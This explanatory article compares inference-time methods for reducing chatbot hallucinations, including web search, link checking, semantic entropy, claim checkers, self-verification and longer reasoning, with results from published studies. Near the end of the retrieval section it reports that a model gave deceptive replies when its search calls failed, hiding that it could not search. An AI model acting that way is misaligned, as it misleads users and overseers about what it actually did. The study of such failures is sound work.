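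## Trials of search, checking and uncertainty signals when a chatbot answers

Developers can also reduce false answers without retraining the model. They can have it search the web, compare several of its own answers, reason for longer, or pass its reply to a checker. These methods add time or expense to every question, whereas training is a one-time expense.

### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks what rate of capital gains tax applies this year. A chatbot with web search handles the question in five steps:

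1. The model decides whether to search and writes a short query, such as "capital gains tax rates 2026".
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the program fetches the text of some of them.
3. The program inserts that text into the model's input, next to the user's question.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual, from the question and the inserted text.
5. The model adds links to the pages it relied on.

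The model's parameters stay the same, but a page that states the current rate makes the model likely to give the right figure, even if its training text mostly contained an old one. In the scientist test, providing full profiles of both scientists removed nearly all the errors.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, ran an early trial with chatbots at Facebook. They gave BART, a model with 400 million parameters, access to Wikipedia. A second network turned the conversation and every passage into lists of numbers, and the system fetched the passages whose numbers best matched the conversation's. One version then averaged over the passages:

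p(reply) = sum of p(passage | conversation) × p(reply | conversation, passage) over all fetched passages

If a passage with a weight of 0.8 makes a reply 90% likely and another with a weight of 0.2 makes it 10% likely, the reply is 74% likely overall. An irrelevant passage therefore does little harm if the system gives it little weight.

Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies from each version on topics that the training conversations had not covered. The most accurate version combined information from all the passages as it wrote.

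| Version | Replies with a factual error | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| Most accurate version, 5 passages | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Same version, 25 passages | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The judges had a stake in the result, but that could hardly explain a drop of 60 points. Retrieving more passages brought back some of the errors, probably because the extra passages were less relevant. Retrieval also made the chatbot's answers depend on how recent its sources were. Without retrieval, the model wrote that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. One version with retrieval gave the correct year, 1977, but called him the current manager of Monaco, a job he had left after the team copied Wikipedia.

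### Current chatbots with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the chatbot had to cite a source for every factual claim. A checking program then read the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, it counted replies that used software packages or functions that do not exist.

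| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Two of the eight scores got worse, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

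OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower hallucination rate for the same GPT model, below 1% with browsing on in each of five areas, including law, finance and news. OpenAI used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and looked for factual errors. Fan and colleagues chose obscure subjects and also counted true claims as hallucinations when the cited source did not support them. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the difference in questions and definitions probably explains most of the gap. Someone with an ordinary question should expect a rate closer to OpenAI's, and someone with an obscure legal question a rate closer to HalluHard's.

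Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent four models the same 1,000 opening messages from real conversations and let each model decide when to search. They then switched off the search tool and repeated the messages that had led to a search. Language models scored the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Messages that led to a search | Score with search | Score without search |
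|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Three of the models clearly benefited from search. The fourth, Claude, searched most often and scored slightly lower with search, perhaps because many of its searches were for things it could already answer. The drop is too small to mean much, because the judges' scores came within one point of human raters' scores only 67% to 77% of the time. All four models scored higher on the messages they chose to answer without searching, so they seem fairly good at recognising when they don't need to search.

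Search also narrows the gap between models. Google's FACTS benchmark has one set of questions to answer from memory and another to answer with search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. Because the two sets differ, these figures do not measure exactly how much search adds.

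### Where retrieval fails

The search engine may return poor sources. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 users, Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's search results but never appeared in Claude's. Two chatbots can therefore answer the same question from very different evidence.

*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that AI agents often made up names when asked to recommend "skills", which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. Web search did not solve the problem, because finding a phrase on a page does not confirm that a skill has that name.

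Misread sources are harder to fix than made-up ones. On questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues counted the two problems separately:

| Model | Faulty reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time. A paper's title appears on many web pages, but its details are often only in a PDF, which the models could not open from their search results.

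Some of what a chatbot writes after a search does not come from the search. Amani and colleagues found no support in any fetched page for at least 15% to 20% of claims. In ChatGPT's replies, these claims scored 2.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A reader who sees links throughout a reply may not realise that some of its claims come from the model's memory.

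Chatbots can make up the links they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems from 2024 and 2025 and found that 3% to 13% of their links led to pages that had probably never existed. It counted a dead link as made up if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real. A Google system that writes long research reports, with about 113 links in each, had the highest rate.

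In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and looks it up in the archive. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another count in the same paper gives 1.8% for GPT-5.1's remaining made-up links. The tool is only 83 lines of code, but it works only if the model acts on its warnings. The small GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. The tool tests only whether a page exists, so the SimpleQA citation would have passed.

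Finally, the search may not run at all. When OpenAI made every browsing call return an error, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a deceptive reply 9.1% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of how often a model fails to mention that it could not search. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, so training can reduce this problem considerably.

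### Semantic entropy

A chatbot that cannot search, or finds nothing useful, could still warn the user that it is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues detect guesses by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning (*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, 2024).

The program samples about ten answers at a temperature of 1. A language model then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one group, and "Rome" belongs in another. The semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups:

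entropy = −sum of (share of answers in the group × log of that share) over all groups

Suppose that nine answers give a chemist's birth year as 1912 and one gives 1921. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.33

If four answers say 1912, three say 1921 and three say 1908, it is

−(0.4 × log 0.4 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 1.09

Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of 2.30. A program that flags anything above 0.7 would accept the first set and flag the second. Counting answers this way works even with commercial chatbots that do not reveal their probabilities. When probabilities are available, the program can use them to weight the groups.

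Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions. On average, it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording and 50% for guessing. Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can phrase one fact in many ways, which raises entropy based on wording even when the answers agree.

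This method works best on questions such as a stranger's birthday. If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability, there is an 88% chance that ten sampled dates will all differ. But if the model gives 97% of its probability to one wrong date, there is a 74% chance that all ten answers will agree, and the entropy will be 0. The method therefore misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions and outdated rules. Overconfidence from post-training makes this worse, because it concentrates probability on one answer whether or not it is right.

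Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite kind of error, one that persists however the question is worded. False alarms are also possible. If a user asks for the name of a French river, ten correct answers could name ten different rivers.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that sampling the extra answers takes five to ten times as much computation. The paper instead trains a simple probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states while it writes a single answer. The probe adds almost no computation per question, but it is usually less accurate than sampling and requires access to the hidden states. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter,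 2024) uses only the probability of the greedy answer and reports results that match or beat sampling. Neither method can detect an error when the model's measured uncertainty is low.

### Checking each claim with a second model

A checker with access to sources can catch errors that a model repeats every time. The program that Fan and colleagues used to mark answers splits each reply into claims. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, reads the relevant pages or PDFs in full and checks whether the cited source supports the claim. On about 120 claims from ten replies, its verdicts matched those of human judges 87.9% of the time. The two human judges agreed with each other 92.5% of the time and took about ten hours to check the claims.

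The searches for those ten replies cost about $0.11 in total, plus the charge for the model that read the results. The whole process cost about a third as much as a checker that used OpenAI's web search. Smaller models can reduce the cost further when the source is already at hand. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small checkers such as MiniCheck detect whether a source supports a claim as well as large models do, at a fraction of the cost. They cannot verify that the source is right.

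A checker that is right 88% of the time can do more harm than good if the chatbot is already reliable. Suppose the checker misjudges 12% of true claims and 12% of false ones, and a chatbot makes 1,000 claims:

| | 30% of claims false | 1% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 264 | 9 |
| False claims missed | 36 | 1 |
| True claims flagged by mistake | 84 | 119 |

Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of false claims in the first chatbot's answers from 30% to about 6%. In the second chatbot's answers, it would remove about 13 true claims for every false one. Flagged claims should therefore be deleted only if the checker is more accurate than the chatbot's answers. Otherwise, they should just be examined more closely.

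*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search helped models detect, locate and correct hallucinations. Strong models gained little, while weak ones gained more but could still do worse than the best models without search.

### Drafting, then verifying

A model can also check its own draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model write a draft, list questions that would test the draft's facts, answer them, and then write a final version. They hid the draft while the model answered the questions, which made the model less likely to repeat the draft's errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, which is another reason to hide the draft.

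In one test, a 65-billion-parameter Llama model had to produce lists, such as politicians born in a certain city. Its draft lists contained an average of 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. After verification, they contained 0.38 right names and 0.68 wrong ones. The method removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the right ones. It took at least four passes through the model instead of one.

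Simply asking a model to look for problems in its answers can make them less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 review and revise its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When nearly all the answers are right, the model has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. An imperfect checker harms a reliable chatbot for the same reason. The damage is probably smaller today, since Queen and Zou found that newer models have largely stopped giving up correct answers when challenged.

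### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to recall facts that it would otherwise miss and to notice contradictions. Fan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on their legal questions, without web search:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

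Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but adding more did not steadily improve its results, and Claude's rate hardly changed. Both models cited more sources at higher reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 went from 647 different references with no reasoning to 920 at high effort, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

Results on ordinary questions are also mixed. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning model were incorrect, compared with 9.6% for its faster model. But for o3, an earlier reasoning model, the rate was 12.7%, almost the same as the 12.9% for GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers. So how a developer trains a model to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

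Newer models may also depend less on long reasoning. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. The comparison may favour Astra somewhat, because the flagged errors came from earlier models.

The longer a model reasons, the longer the user waits. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer produces 11 times as much text as one that answers directly. Reasoning also cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

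### A grammar-correction pass

A second pass can also correct a reply's language. In *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System*, Chen, Heininger and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 correct basketball reports that a rule-based program had produced in French, German and Spanish. The program's rules were machine-translated from English, so the reports contained many errors, such as a singular noun where German needs a plural. GPT-4 also judged the results.

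| Language | Flagged sentences that had an error | Errors found | Revisions that improved the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94% | 92% | 59% |
| German | 96% | 55% | 31% |
| Spanish | 98% | 85% | 62% |

In a set of 100 German sentences, GPT-4 would find about 26 of the 47 ungrammatical ones. Fewer than a third of its German revisions improved the text. Some were inaccurate, and others changed correct sentences. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that a person approve each change. The true results could be better or worse, because a model that judges its own corrections may miss the same errors twice.

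A correction pass rereads the whole reply and rewrites much of it, so it can roughly double the text the model produces. In English, there is little left to correct, and truncated sampling already prevents most stray words with almost no extra computation. Languages with little training text need correction most, but a general-purpose model is likely to be a poor judge of them for the same reason it writes them badly. A checker with extra training in the language would be a better choice.

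### Comparing the methods

The effects in the table come from different models and tests, so they do not show which method works best.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Extra cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Missing or outdated facts | Hallucinations fell from 53.8% to 38.2% (GPT-5.2) and from 60.0% to 30.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Searches and longer inputs | Poor or misread sources |
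| Link checker | Dead or made-up links | Dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1% | A quick test of each link | Real pages that do not support the claim |
| Semantic entropy | Guesses | Ranked wrong answers as more uncertain 79% of the time | 5 to 10 times the computation | Errors the model repeats |
| Second-model checking | Unsupported claims | Agreed with people on 88% of claims | Up to five searches per claim | Errors in the source |
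| Drafting, then verifying | False details in a draft | Removed 77% of wrong names and 36% of right ones | At least four passes instead of one | Errors the model repeats when asked separately |
| Longer reasoning | Facts the model fails to recall | Hallucinations fell from 46.4% to 25.7% (GPT-5.2), with no clear change for Claude Opus 4.5 | Often several times as much text | Facts the model never learned |
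| Grammar correction | Language errors | 31% to 62% of revisions improved the text | A second pass over the reply | Languages the checker has not learned well |

Combining these methods helps more when they miss different errors. Two checks that each miss 20% of false answers would together miss 4% if their failures were unrelated. If both rely on the same model's memory, they will often miss the same false answers, and together could still miss close to 20%. A check against outside sources is therefore a better addition to semantic entropy than asking the same model again.
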